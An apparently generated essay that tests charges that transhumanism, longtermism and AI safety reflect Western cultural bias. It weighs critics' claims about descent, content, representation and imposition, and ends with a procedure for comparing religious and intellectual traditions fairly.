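# Is AI futurism Western? Testing charges of cultural bias against transhumanism and AI safety

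## What is AI futurism, and what does it mean to call it Western?

AI futurism is a family of views on which advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence, may soon transform human life or end it. The hopes come mostly from transhumanists, who think people should be free to use technology to extend life and surpass present human abilities, and the fears mostly from people in AI safety, who work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over very capable ones. People who hold these views usually present them as relevant to all of humanity. Critics say the views are Western, and describe them as secularized Christianity, a descendant of British and American eugenics, or the outlook of a rich and narrow class in California. Defenders reply that people in China, India and the Islamic world had comparable hopes and fears long ago, and some add that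 the critics themselves cannot see past their own culture.

The dispute over immortality is a typical example. Truthdig's 2023 article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, by the philosopher Émile Torres, describes transhumanism as a secular religion that twentieth-century atheists invented because their lives lacked the meaning that faith gives believers. In Torres's account, it has a heaven that humans build for themselves, promises eternal life "just like Christianity", and offers a form of resurrection, since the company Alcor freezes its dead customers in the hope that later technology will revive them. A defender can point out that Daoist alchemists in China were making elixirs of immortality by the second century BCE, before Christianity existed. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, has counted magical medicine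 and spiritual disciplines from around the world among the forerunners of transhumanism.

Torres has shown a fairly detailed resemblance, but not descent. To show descent, we would want evidence that particular transhumanists took the hope from Christian teaching, or at least that the hope makes little sense to people who were never taught Christianity. A resemblance between ideas in two traditions (a *parallel*) can come from contact between them, from shared causes such as death, which everyone faces, or from describing both ideas so loosely that they are bound to match.

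The defender has shown that people without Christianity have wanted unending bodily life and worked for it. This refutes the claim that only a Christian culture could produce such a wish, but it does not show where Californians got theirs. The worry about loose description also applies, because the alchemists hoped to return the body to the state of the cosmos before time unfolded, which is rather different from copying a mind onto a computer. Both parties could be right, since the wish may be nearly universal and the Californian version may still be Christian in form.

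Two religious writers have debated a version of this argument in print. Michael Baggot, a Catholic professor of bioethics in Rome, traced transhumanist ideas of salvation to Christian orthodoxies and heresies, and urged transhumanists to look instead to *theosis*, the doctrine that humans can become godlike through divine grace. Cannon (2024), a Mormon transhumanist, replied in *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology*. (Eschatology is doctrine about the final destiny of persons or of the world.) Cannon did not deny the borrowing, and agreed that many secular transhumanists are religious without recognising it, but objected that Baggot had treated transhumanism as secular by nature and ignored its Mormon and Christian branches. Cannon also embraces theosis as a reason to be a transhumanist. Since Cannon sees the Christian content that Torres criticises as a point in transhumanism's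 favour, anyone who wants to count it against transhumanism needs a further premise.

### The views, and how they come apart

The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name in a 1957 essay, but the ideas are older. Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), begin its modern history with two British socialists of the 1920s, the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal, who thought science would let humanity take control of its own evolution. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives examples of what transhumanists want: indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's.

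Writers differ over how strong a commitment "transhumanism" implies. It may mean only that people should be free to enhance themselves. Torres's later essay, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, uses a stronger definition, on which we *should* re-engineer humanity and so produce one or more "posthuman" species. The choice of definition affects estimates of how many people are transhumanists. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is one. A commenter on the essay, using Torres's definition, guessed 5 to 10 per cent of adults there and under 20 per cent of employees at technology companies. Neither had survey data, so I would not rely on either estimate.

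An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Torres, writing in Truthdig, defines it as any event that would stop us from creating a posthuman utopia full of happy digital people. Both definitions include extinction, but they differ on what counts as losing humanity's prospects. Someone who thinks humanity's best prospects lie in becoming posthuman may have to count a contented but permanently unenhanced humanity as a catastrophe. Someone without that ideal doesn't have to, and can still worry about a plague or a war that kills everyone. Torres's hostile definition is therefore accurate for only some of the people who use the term.

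Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Its best-known argument multiplies numbers of future lives by probabilities. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10^58 people living in computer simulations, and compares it with the 1.3 billion people now in poverty. If each future life counts as much as a present one, an action that lowers the chance of losing that future by one part in 10^40 is worth 10^18 lives, hundreds of millions of times the number of people now poor. A longtermist can reject this calculation, because the definition allows giving extra weight to people alive now or distrusting probabilities that small.

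TESCREAL is an acronym that Torres coined while working with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, for seven views that they treat as one bundle. Transhumanism comes first and longtermism last. Between them are:

- Extropianism, the libertarian transhumanist movement that formed in California around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s
- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will bring change too fast for people to comprehend
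- cosmism, in its modern form a programme of merging with machines and spreading through space
- Rationalism, a community that grew up around the website LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason and decide
- Effective Altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing most good.

The case for treating these ideologies as a bundle is largely historical, and much of it is well supported. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice on the danger of AI, took part in the Extropian movement before founding Rationalism. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. But overlapping membership does not make one belief follow from another, and Torres has changed the definition of who belongs. In 2023, a "TESCREAList" was anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. In the later essay, Torres requires that a person want to bring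 posthumans into being, and accepts that this excludes some effective altruists. An effective altruist who is also a longtermist, but who wants humans to go on much as they are, meets the first definition but not the second.

A person can therefore fear AI and reject transhumanism. A parent who thinks an uncontrolled AI might kill everyone now alive has enough reason to want it stopped, even if they don't want to live for a thousand years and have no opinion about simulated people. People can also embrace transhumanism without fearing AI. Haldane and Bernal hoped to remake the species decades before anyone worked on AI safety, and today's "accelerationists" want powerful AI quickly. Torres argues that the accelerationist Gil Verdon and the pessimist Yudkowsky both look forward to posthumans colonising the universe, and that their only significant disagreement is about whether AI must share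 human values before we release it. That may be a fair account of those two men, but it does not describe the parent, who can fear AI without hoping for a posthuman future.

### What "Western" can mean

"Western" can name a region, usually Europe and North America. There is good evidence that transhumanism, as an organised movement, is Western in this sense. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, describes it as primarily an American secular scientific project with growing international reach, and Bell and Taillandier trace the shift of its centre from Britain to the United States. They also note that fantasies of human improvement occur "across time and cultures", but date the form based on Darwin and genetics to the twentieth century. Their article deals by design with thinkers in Britain and the United States, so it does not show that there was nothing elsewhere.

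"Western" can also refer to an inherited tradition. Baggot means a Christian one, but it can also be secular. Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* refers to humanism as the worldview that underpinned Western thought for several centuries, and transhumanists often claim humanism and the Enlightenment as their ancestry.

Other critics are referring to a social class. Torres, writing of "the Silicon Valley worldview", is criticizing a group of executives, investors and engineers. Most people in Europe and North America do not belong to this group, but a wealthy engineer in Bangalore might. The class description fits some periods better than others, since Bernal was a Marxist who wanted to abolish capitalism.

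Finally, "Western" can refer to a position of power. Farman recounts the criticism that humanism's supposedly universal "human" was used to exclude women, Africans and Indigenous peoples, and to justify slavery and colonial rule. A critic who applies this to AI is asking who gets to decide what humanity should become. A government or company in Asia could hold that position too, which would make "Western" a confusing name for it.

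Whole civilisations change sides as the definition changes.

| | As a region | As a religious inheritance | As a position of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | Mostly outside, despite centuries of Muslim life in Spain and the Balkans | Outside if the inheritance is Christian; inside if it is the monotheism of Abraham, with a resurrection and a last judgement | Outside where Europeans colonised Muslims; harder to place where the Ottomans ruled Christians |
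| Russia | Partly in Europe, mostly in Asia | Inside if any Christianity counts; outside if only Catholics and Protestants do | An empire with its own colonised peoples, and the West's rival in the Cold War |
| Latin America | Outside, if the region is Europe and the English-speaking north | Inside, as mainly Catholic | Colonised by Europeans, then governed largely by their descendants |

Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, wanted science to raise the dead, and historians often list him as an early transhumanist. Whether he is evidence for or against the charge that transhumanism is Western depends on whether Russia counts as part of the West. FM-2030, originally Fereidoun Esfandiary, was an Iranian-American futurist who did much to popularise transhumanism in the 1970s and taught in New York and Los Angeles. Critics who define "Western" by where someone worked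 could cite him, as could defenders who define it by where someone came from.

A tradition is a body of ideas and practices that people hand down, including their disagreements. Alchemy was highly regarded in imperial China, but twentieth-century Chinese reformers classed it as superstition and tried to get rid of it, so it is misleading to speak of "the Chinese view of immortality." Transhumanists now claim a wide range of predecessors. These claims show whom they admire, but it takes separate evidence to show that they learned anything from them.

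### The charge and the counter-charge

The charge of Western bias is the objection that a proposal presented as universal reflects the history, values or interests of Europe and North America. A critic has to show that the proposal does claim to hold for everyone, and that it depends on a premise that people elsewhere have no reason to share or brings benefits mainly to the people proposing it. The critic should also say which sense of "Western" they mean. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises her and Torres's argument that much of the drive to build human-level AI has its roots in the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They are claiming historical descent from a tradition in two countries, so evidence of similar aims elsewhere, such as the Daoist search for elixirs of immortality, would not refute them.

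The counter-charge of parochialism is that the critics themselves judge by one culture's standards or overlook similar ideas elsewhere. "Parochial" here has roughly the sense Farman gives it, of concerns that pertain only to one's own group, whether the group is defined by religion, ethnicity or geography. Evidence for the charge has to come from the critics' work: what they compare, what they leave out, and whether they would make the same complaint about a different people. Pointing to a Chinese or Indian parallel is not enough on its own, because a critic may know the parallel well and have a reason for thinking it irrelevant.

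In *The Great Idolatry*, a Substack writer notes that most critics of TESCREAL are friendly to religion in general and would object if anyone dismissed another belief system for being religious, and asks why they make an exception for this one. The question is a good one, and a critic could answer that the fault lies in presenting a faith as science, which a church does not do. The writer also traces the critics' own outlook to Jesuit and Anglican polemics against Calvinism and Jansenism, a strict Catholic movement that its opponents likened to Calvinism. Gebru and Torres offer the same kind of genealogy for transhumanism, and both need proof that the ideas passed from one generation to the next. The writer concedes that the summary is "hugely oversimplified".

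Even if this argument succeeded completely, it would not settle the original charge. An engineer in California may wrongly assume that everyone shares a local hope, and a critic in New York may also wrongly assume that Christianity is the only tradition with a heaven. It is equally possible that only one of them is mistaken, or that neither is.

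## What exactly do the critics claim?

In the Truthdig article, Torres traces the TESCREAL bundle to eugenics and, near the end, calls its vision of utopia deeply impoverished. Torres writes that affluent white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley thought up nearly all of this vision and now want to impose it on the rest of humanity.

The critics make four accusations, which concern where the ideas came from (descent), what values they depend on (content), who had a say in them (representation) and what their holders do to other people (imposition). Critics tend to run these together, but each needs its own kind of evidence. A historian could settle the question of descent in an archive, for example, without learning whether anyone is forcing the ideas on Kenyans.

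| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Descent: the idea came from the West | Letters, citations, teachers or memberships that link today's futurists to a Western source | Records showing that they got the idea elsewhere, or had it before they met the source |
| Content: the idea carries values particular to the West | A value that the argument cannot do without and that most people elsewhere reject | People elsewhere who reach the same conclusion from their own values, or an argument that still works without the value |
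| Representation: few others had a say | Lists of who wrote, paid and decided, with hardly anyone from elsewhere on them | People from elsewhere among those who decide, with a record of changing the outcome |
| Imposition: its holders force it on others as universal | People who bear the effects and have no means of refusing | People who chose it, or who could refuse at little cost |

### Descent

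Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and popular culture, gave the name "apocalyptic AI" to a genre of popular science in which AI researchers promise that intelligent machines will first build a paradise for us and later take us into it as software. Geraci's main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Tirosh-Samuelson summarises the argument, which has roughly these steps:

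1. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the present world and expected a new one to replace it.
2. They believed that the saved would live there in purified bodies.
3. They were sure of the outcome, because God would defeat evil.
4. Kurzweil and Moravec feel a similar alienation, mostly from the biological body. They expect an abrupt break, the Singularity, after which minds will live on in virtual bodies. They are just as sure of the outcome, though evolution has taken over God's part.
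5. Their movement therefore "never strays far from the apocalyptic traditions of Western culture".

This argument is stronger than saying that both groups have a heaven. Many optimists expect a good future, but few believe they will inevitably exchange their bodies for better ones on a set schedule.

It still doesn't explain how the pattern got from ancient Judea to Kurzweil. Tirosh-Samuelson considers several possible routes. Hegel, who trained at a Lutheran seminary, turned the Incarnation into a theory in which spirit becomes conscious of itself through human history. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman finds the same idea in Kurzweil, who expects intelligence to spread until the universe wakes up. Fedorov, who was Russian Orthodox, wanted to raise the dead, and Kurzweil has talked to *Rolling Stone* about using technology to bring back his father. Tirosh-Samuelson grants that Kurzweil may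 not have known the details of Fedorov's theology, and adds that rabbis also teach the resurrection of the dead and that Kurzweil comes from a Jewish family. She leaves the history of his beliefs to a separate study. Kurzweil's ideas therefore have possible Lutheran, Russian Orthodox and rabbinic sources, but there is no evidence that he took them from any of the three. He might also have thought of resurrection himself because he misses his father.

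The transhumanist Gregory Jordan, whom Tirosh-Samuelson also cites, attributes the similarities between transhumanism and religion to ambitions and longings all people share. We can't tell from the similarities alone whether Jordan or Geraci is right. Historians have had the same trouble with the idea of progress in general, over which Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg disagreed decades ago.

Some critics, including some in human-computer interaction, trace AI futurism to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Cistercian monk. Joachim divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. In the last age, which always seemed about to begin, people would have direct spiritual knowledge. Kurzweil divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the awakening of the universe. Grouped in pairs, these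 epochs line up with Joachim's three ages. But any six stages can be grouped in pairs, and most stories of progress put the greatest knowledge at the end. The parallel would be more convincing if one of Kurzweil's epochs made sense only as a leftover from Joachim.

The best evidence of religious descent concerns Julian Huxley, who published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927. Huxley said openly that he was offering a new religion, so the critics don't have to infer this link from patterns. But Tirosh-Samuelson describes his religion as pantheistic, and it centred on developing the possibilities of the human mind. The critics' best-documented link is therefore not to the apocalyptic religion that Geraci describes.

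Gebru and Torres trace people more than themes. Anuja Jaiswal (2025), who summarised their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says they used writings by leading figures in the push for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), journalists' investigations of projects and money, and histories of eugenics. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, that the other six ideologies are closely connected to it, and that all seven therefore share a lineage going back to the first eugenicists.

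Common descent is one of their grounds for treating the seven as a single bundle. Jaiswal lists four grounds, but the first covers two different things, so it is clearer to count five:

- All seven ideologies go back through transhumanism to eugenics.
- The same people turn up in several of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman among others.
- Their members expect either utopia or apocalypse, depending on whether AGI shares human values.
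- Leading figures have made discriminatory remarks, supported the work of Charles Murray, whom the paper associates with scientific racism, and shown a preoccupation with IQ.
- Current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, which gives it great influence.

Shared ancestry and shared membership are good reasons for studying the seven together. Influence is a strange reason, since the oil and sugar industries have both had enormous influence but are still separate industries.

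The claim of eugenic ancestry is strongest for transhumanism itself, because Huxley was also president of the British Eugenics Society. It is weaker for Effective Altruism, because tracing that movement to eugenics alone leaves out the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief, which strongly influenced its founders.

### Content

Even if these ideas did not descend from Western thought, they could still depend on values that most people outside the West do not share. *Transhumanism's WEIRD Religion* (Bishop, 2024) makes this case most directly. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic. Psychologists coined the label for the unusual societies that supplied most of their experimental subjects.

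Bishop relies on the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who thought that societies protect their own morality with a body of myth, which he called static religion. According to Bishop, transhumanists start from the morality and political economy of WEIRD societies. They add a mechanical picture of everything, including human moral life, and set both inside a story in which evolution gives life its meaning. The story leads to the posthuman, a kind of god that humans are to become by mastering their transformation. Bishop concludes that transhumanism is a static religion because it has pieties, dogmas and a complete view of reality and morals.

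If societies in general have static religions, finding one among transhumanists does not support the charge of Western bias. The rest of Bishop's argument would support it if Bishop can name a value that transhumanists need and that people elsewhere reject. Political economy is a poor candidate, since Haldane and Bernal were both Communists. Freedom to do as one likes with one's own body is a better one, since many transhumanists define their view by it, though a government could also pursue human enhancement by decree.

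The label WEIRD is also a problem because it combines five properties, and being Western is only one of them. Japan and South Korea have the other four. If Seoul turned out to have more transhumanists than rural Portugal, we should suspect that money and schooling explain the pattern better than Western values do.

Tirosh-Samuelson reaches a similar conclusion, that transhumanism functions as a religion, by comparing the features of the two. Religions tend to have a moral code, a comprehensive worldview and a group that lives by it. Transhumanists pursue perfection, want to end poverty and suffering, see history as progress and hope to transcend the human condition. They also have leaders and authoritative texts. They share a strong interest in the world's final state with the Western monotheisms in particular. They differ from traditional believers mainly in relying on technology rather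 than prayer, ritual and moral discipline. On this argument, transhumanists have transferred the power to save from God to machines.

Tirosh-Samuelson applies this to only part of the movement. She calls transhumanists who want to improve people's health and abilities now "straightforwardly secular" and finds the religious themes among those who hope for immortality as software. She also agrees with the sociologist James Hughes that Buddhism and Shinto are much more open to the transhumanist project. This makes it harder to cite the essay as evidence that transhumanism's content is Western. If Shinto priests accept the project more easily than Catholic theologians do, it is hard to call its values Christian, whatever its history.

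Geraci's work on robots is better evidence because it compares two countries. In Japan, Shinto priests consecrated early robots, and engineers liked to build humanoid ones. American engineers avoided the human form, which Geraci links to a wish to transcend the body. If that is right, religious background affects what engineers want to build, and the hope of escaping into software may be more culturally specific than the hope of a longer life. But since Geraci published this in 2006, Tesla and other American companies have built humanoid robots, and no change in American religion explains the shift.

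Gebru and Torres also object to the content of these attitudes. For example, Torres cites an account in Vox by a former effective altruist, who reported that leaders of the movement tested a scoring system that took points off members with an IQ below 120 and members who worked on global poverty or climate change. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, claims more broadly that the whole bundle relies on the early eugenicists' conception of intelligence.

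The scoring system deserves criticism. But to show that such attitudes are part of the case for AI safety, a critic has to identify a step in the argument that depends on them. The argument that we might be unable to stop a machine that plans better than we do requires that machines can become better planners than people, but not that some groups of people are more intelligent than others.

### Representation

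In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), the computing scholar Syed Mustafa Ali builds on a 2019 argument about AI, the apocalypse and whiteness. As part of that argument, Ali says that the people behind apocalyptic AI are predominantly white, male and Western, however international their organisations look. As an example, Ali cites a 2017 feature in the British edition of *Wired* about people protecting the world from existential threats. The photograph showed six of them, all white Europeans, four of them men.

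Torres's remark about affluent white men makes the same claim, which is probably broadly right, but a snapshot is limited evidence. A count of authors, donors, board members and signatories over several years would be better. Even that would only be a start, because it wouldn't show whether a board listens to all its members.

If critics are right that some groups are underrepresented in AI futurism, their complaint is about procedure. The remedy is to give more people a say, even if the newcomers then agree with all the field's existing views.

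*Whose Safety?* makes a similar-sounding charge, but about who benefits. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that Europeans defined "Man" in their own image, to argue that the humanity AI futurists promise to liberate does not really include Black and marginalised people. As a claim about extinction, this is plainly wrong, since preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone would save Black and marginalised people too.

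The charge of cultural bias is stronger against AI futurists' ideas of utopia and their priorities. Torres quotes Bostrom describing disasters that do not threaten humanity's long-term future as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". People who expect to live through such disasters have good reason to ask whose point of view this reflects.

### Imposition

Ali thinks Geraci missed something important by leaving out race, and by writing of "our" religious concerns as if the whole world had inherited them. Ali's own argument starts in 1492, when Europeans began to build a world order that ranked themselves as fully human and other peoples as less so. The ranking has stayed the same while the name for the top rank has changed from Christian to European to white to Western. Ali calls this "algorithmic racism", comparing it to a procedure that runs repeatedly with new terms.

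When people lower in the ranking contest it, those at the top feel that their world is ending. Ali calls this "white crisis", and alarmed books about it were already appearing in the 1920s. In recent decades, non-white critics have challenged the European idea of the human itself. Transhumanists, on Ali's account, respond by adding a higher rank, the transhuman, which puts white Westerners on top again. Ali sees talk of existential risk as, at the very least, a rhetorical strategy for keeping that position. Ali presents white crisis as one cause of transhumanism among others.

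At its best, Ali's argument explains why becoming more than human should seem urgent just when everyone had officially been recognized as human, which the other critics don't address. It also implies that fear of AI should be strongest among the people with most to lose from the end of white dominance, and that it should rise and fall with challenges to that dominance. Researchers in China or India who have the same fear for the same reasons would be evidence against the argument, as would people of any background whose fear changes with what AI systems can do. But the word "contributes" makes the claim hard to test, because if white crisis is one cause among many, and perhaps a small one, almost no observation could rule it out.

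Critics in human-computer interaction make a version of the charge that does not depend on anyone's motives. Joachim promised one salvation for all of humanity, and Christians carried such promises to peoples who had not asked for them. AI futurists now promise one superintelligence that will transform everyone. The critics argue that this promise makes other peoples' ideas about mind, spirit and kinship look like stages that humanity will leave behind. They want many AIs instead, each built within a particular people's traditions, and they point to proposals by Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thinkers.

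Tirosh-Samuelson's essay contains some support for this. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist and transhumanist with a senior post at the US National Science Foundation, predicted that technological immortality would "put religions largely out of business". That would be an imposition if believers could not decline the technology, for instance because employers would hire only enhanced people, but not if they left their churches by choice.

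Gebru and Torres make the most concrete case. They argue that companies pursuing AGI build systems with no defined purpose, so nobody can design proper tests for them. They add that the companies use a great deal of energy and other resources, and that marginalised groups bear a disproportionate share of the harm. They also argue that talk of extinction is useful to the companies. DAIR accuses the companies of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

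The fear of extinction has reached governments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco to the European Parliament in 2023. They also describe SB 1047, a Californian bill that the center helped to draft, which would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. The center clearly has influence, and people who dislike its views may well resent that, but von der Leyen was free to ignore the warning and California's governor vetoed the bill.

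The charge of imposition is also much stronger against people who build AI than against people who fear it. A company that releases a powerful system may change the lives of farmers in Malawi who have never heard of it, while a campaigner against the release wants less to happen to those farmers without their consent. Critics answer that the builders and the worriers are often the same people. *Whose Safety?* holds that the threat of apocalypse drives members of the bundle to build AGI first, and Jaiswal reports that prominent figures who warn of doom also think the potential benefits justify the risk. Such people need to answer both complaints, unlike someone who wants nobody to build AGI.

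### How the claims come apart

The metric system came from revolutionary France. French scientists designed it with little outside help, and Napoleon's armies carried it across much of Europe. A critic could therefore support the charges of descent, representation and imposition. But the system does not depend on any particularly French value, and people all over the world who count in tens have found it convenient.

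The claims about AI futurism can be separated in the same way. If Hughes is right about Buddhism, and most Japanese Buddhists would welcome much longer lives, then the claim that the hope has Western content is weaker. But this would not give Japanese Buddhists any say in OpenAI's decisions, so the claim about representation would be as strong as before.

Suppose OpenAI fills half its board with people from Lagos, Jakarta and São Paulo, all of whom studied at Stanford and agree with the other half. Representation would improve, at least on paper, but the content of the board's views would stay the same. Or suppose a historian finds Kurzweil's own copy of Joachim, heavily underlined. That would be strong evidence that Kurzweil's ideas descend from Joachim's, but we still would not know whether anyone in Jakarta objects to living longer.

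Defenders who answer every critic with a list of ancient parallels do not address complaints about who sits on the boards. Critics, in turn, often document where the ideas came from and then write as though they had also proved their other claims.

### The assumptions in 81 papers

Most of these critics focus on a few famous authors, such as Kurzweil, Moravec and Bostrom. Ordinary academic papers on AI and existential risk might be quite different. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 of these papers, looking for assumptions that their authors had not defended or had not noticed.

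They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, on 27 September 2024, using terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search produced 233 results. After removing 45 duplicates, they screened the other 188, mainly by abstract, kept 110, and dropped another 29 after closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers with a shared coding sheet. They wanted to know how each paper defined AI and its risks, how it handled time and probability, and what it said about the social and material conditions that AI depends on.

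Many of the writers treated AI as humanity's competitor and measured its progress by games and tests. A large share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and some expected these to appear once algorithms performed well enough. The reviewers point out that this assumes functionalism, the theory that mental states depend on what a system does, not what it is made of.

Numerical forecasts were very common. The philosopher Leonard Dung argued that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100, while Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini suggested that AI agents built on language models could lower the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, investment, ownership or politics, so in most of them AI seems to develop by itself.

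It is hard to say whether any of this is Western. The reviewers don't report where the authors lived or studied, and they included only papers in English. Two details suggest a limited outlook. One paper proposed basing long-term AI safety on "negative" human rights, such as the right to property and the right not to be tortured, which the reviewers say lawyers discuss as rights of non-interference mainly in the United States. The reviewers also complain that none of the papers started its scenarios from the rise of Africa or China's own vision of AI. That is a real omission, but they make the same complaint about inflation, financial bubbles and the costs of climate change, which Western authors have no cultural reason to overlook.

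Functionalism gives the charge of Western bias little support. The reviewers object that philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and biologists have disputed it for decades, and many of those opponents worked in Europe and North America. It is hardly the outlook of the West, though it may be that of engineers, who along with computer scientists wrote most of the papers. The fear of losing control does not always depend on functionalism either. In another of the papers, Dung requires only that an AI outperform humans in strategically important areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking, which leaves open whether the AI feels anything.

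There are other reasons for caution. The reviewers write "many" and "a considerable proportion" without giving counts, so an assumption they call common might appear in 30 papers or in 70. They acknowledge that the databases leave out some views, and that critics of the field seem to publish elsewhere. Many of the field's leading figures also publish elsewhere, mostly in books and blogs. The reviewers also have their own position, which is that most of these scenarios are speculation that distracts regulators from present harms.

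Their list of papers is public, so someone could do the counting. To test for Western bias, that person would also have to record each author's country and training, repeat the search in Chinese, Arabic and other languages, and see whether the assumptions change.

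## How can the same objection be put fairly to different traditions?

Gebru and Torres criticize transhumanism because eugenicists developed it. According to the Substack essay *Against TESCREALISM*, John Rawls, one of the most admired political philosophers of the twentieth century, also supported eugenics. The writer responds to the criticism by asking whether we should then discount all of Rawls's ideas and every idea that stems from them. The writer presumes that we shouldn't, and concludes that Torres condemns ideas for their origins only when they belong to opponents.

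This attempts even application, which means putting the same objection, in the same words, to every tradition that has the relevant feature. It fairly challenges anyone who thinks eugenic ancestry is enough to condemn a tradition. But Gebru and Torres also cite discriminatory remarks by leading figures, and the essay does not show that Rawls's followers make such remarks. The writer also chose the comparison already knowing what result it would give.

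### A procedure in five steps

A fairer test would go like this:

1. Restate the objection without naming a culture, a religion or a place.
2. List the features that a view must have for the objection to apply.
3. Choose the comparison cases before looking up the answers.
4. Record the differences between the cases as well as the likenesses.
5. Give every case with those features the same verdict, or name the difference that justifies another one.

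The first step, removing the culture's name, might turn "transhumanism is Christian salvation in disguise" into "this view promises its followers rescue from death and calls the promise science". If no objection remains without the word "Christian" or "Western", the critic was objecting only to the culture. A claim about where an idea came from has to name a place, but we can still restate the accompanying complaint without naming one. For instance, it might become "we should distrust any idea whose early supporters wanted to control who had children".

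The features should be definite enough that two people who disagree about transhumanism could agree on whether a case has them. "Utopian" is too vague, but "expects an end to poverty, illness and death within a century" is probably clear enough. The rule for choosing cases should be just as definite, such as the five largest religions and the two largest secular movements of the last century. It helps to include a tradition that the critic admires and one that seems to lack the features, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the list distinguishes some traditions from others.

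The fourth step guards against people's tendency to record only what suits them. In *Elements of a Comparative Methodology in the Study of Religion*, Freiberger (2018) warns against studies that look only for similarities or only for differences. Some scholars stress similarities with a political conflict in mind, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, while others stress differences to show that one religious group is superior. Defenders of transhumanism are tempted to look only for similarities, because each one makes their hope seem more universal. Critics who want to call transhumanism Western have a motive to collect its similarities to Christianity and its differences from every other tradition.

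People can do all this and still ignore the result. In *Parallelomania*, Sandmel (1962) describes a five-volume commentary in which two German scholars, Strack and Billerbeck, collected rabbinic parallels to the New Testament. He says that even where Jesus and the rabbis seem to say exactly the same thing, the commentators argue that Jesus said it better. Sandmel, a rabbi who specialised in the New Testament, found the opposite bias in Gerald Friedlander, who held that whatever was good in the Sermon on the Mount came from Jewish sources and that the rest wasn't very good.

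Anyone who says that an idea is peculiar to the West is already comparing traditions, because this implies that people elsewhere lack it. A decolonial critic who rejects comparison therefore has to give up that claim too. Some critics would still reject comparison. As Freidenreich recounts in *Comparisons compared* (2004), postmodernist scholars attacked comparative religion for its association with colonialism, for playing down differences and for taking religious practices out of context, and many wanted to stop comparing religions altogether. But Jonathan Z. Smith, among the most influential of these scholars, ended his attack by insisting that the field needed a defensible way to compare.

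### Common mistakes

Sandmel used the term "parallelomania" for a habit of exaggerating the similarity between two texts and then explaining it as borrowing in a particular direction. This involves three claims, any of which may be false: that the passages match, that one writer used the other, and that we know who used whom. For example, the "unwritten law" of Philo of Alexandria, a first-century Jewish philosopher, and the "oral Torah" of the rabbis sound alike but refer to different things. Philo was discussing how statutes relate to the law of nature, while the rabbis were discussing the authority of explanations of the Pentateuch, the first five books of the Bible. "Transcendence" needs the same check, because an engineer who wants to transcend biology and a monk who wants to transcend desire may have unrelated goals despite using the same word.

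Smith, in *In Comparison a Magic Dwells* (1982), explains how good scholars come to mistake resemblance for influence. A scholar studying something for its uniqueness suddenly remembers having seen something like it before, then turns that private experience into a theory of influence or borrowing. Smith likens this to magic as Victorian anthropologists understood it, in which the magician takes an association of ideas for a connection between things. Someone familiar with Joachim of Fiore may well have this experience when reading Kurzweil, but it is mainly evidence of what that person has read.

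Another mistake is to describe traditions so abstractly that everything matches. "A promise of relief from suffering through special knowledge that few people have" fits transhumanism and the ancient Gnostics, but it also fits dentistry. Trying a description on something plainly irrelevant quickly exposes this problem. A critic can also describe a fault so narrowly that only the opponent can have it. If the complaint is about people who want to live forever *as software*, no Catholic or Daoist alchemist can be guilty of it, and the critic has to explain why "as software" makes the wish worse.

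Picking only favourable cases is easy, even by accident. *Against TESCREALISM* illustrates this with an argument against democracy: democracy belongs to "Demotism", the family of ideologies based on rule by the people, which also includes fascism and communism, and Demotism has killed a great many people. Someone who wants to discredit a view can nearly always group it with bad ones. Defenders of transhumanism do something similar when they list every ancient people who sought immortality and leave out those who thought the search foolish.

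A long list of parallels between two traditions can hide a basic disagreement. Sandmel pointed out that even if there were 259 real parallels between Paul's letters and the rabbis, Paul and the rabbis could still have opposite views of the Torah. Omissions can matter more than the parallels listed. Strack and Billerbeck concluded that Judaism teaches hatred of enemies, but they left out passages such as Matthew 23, in which Jesus denounces the scribes and Pharisees at length.

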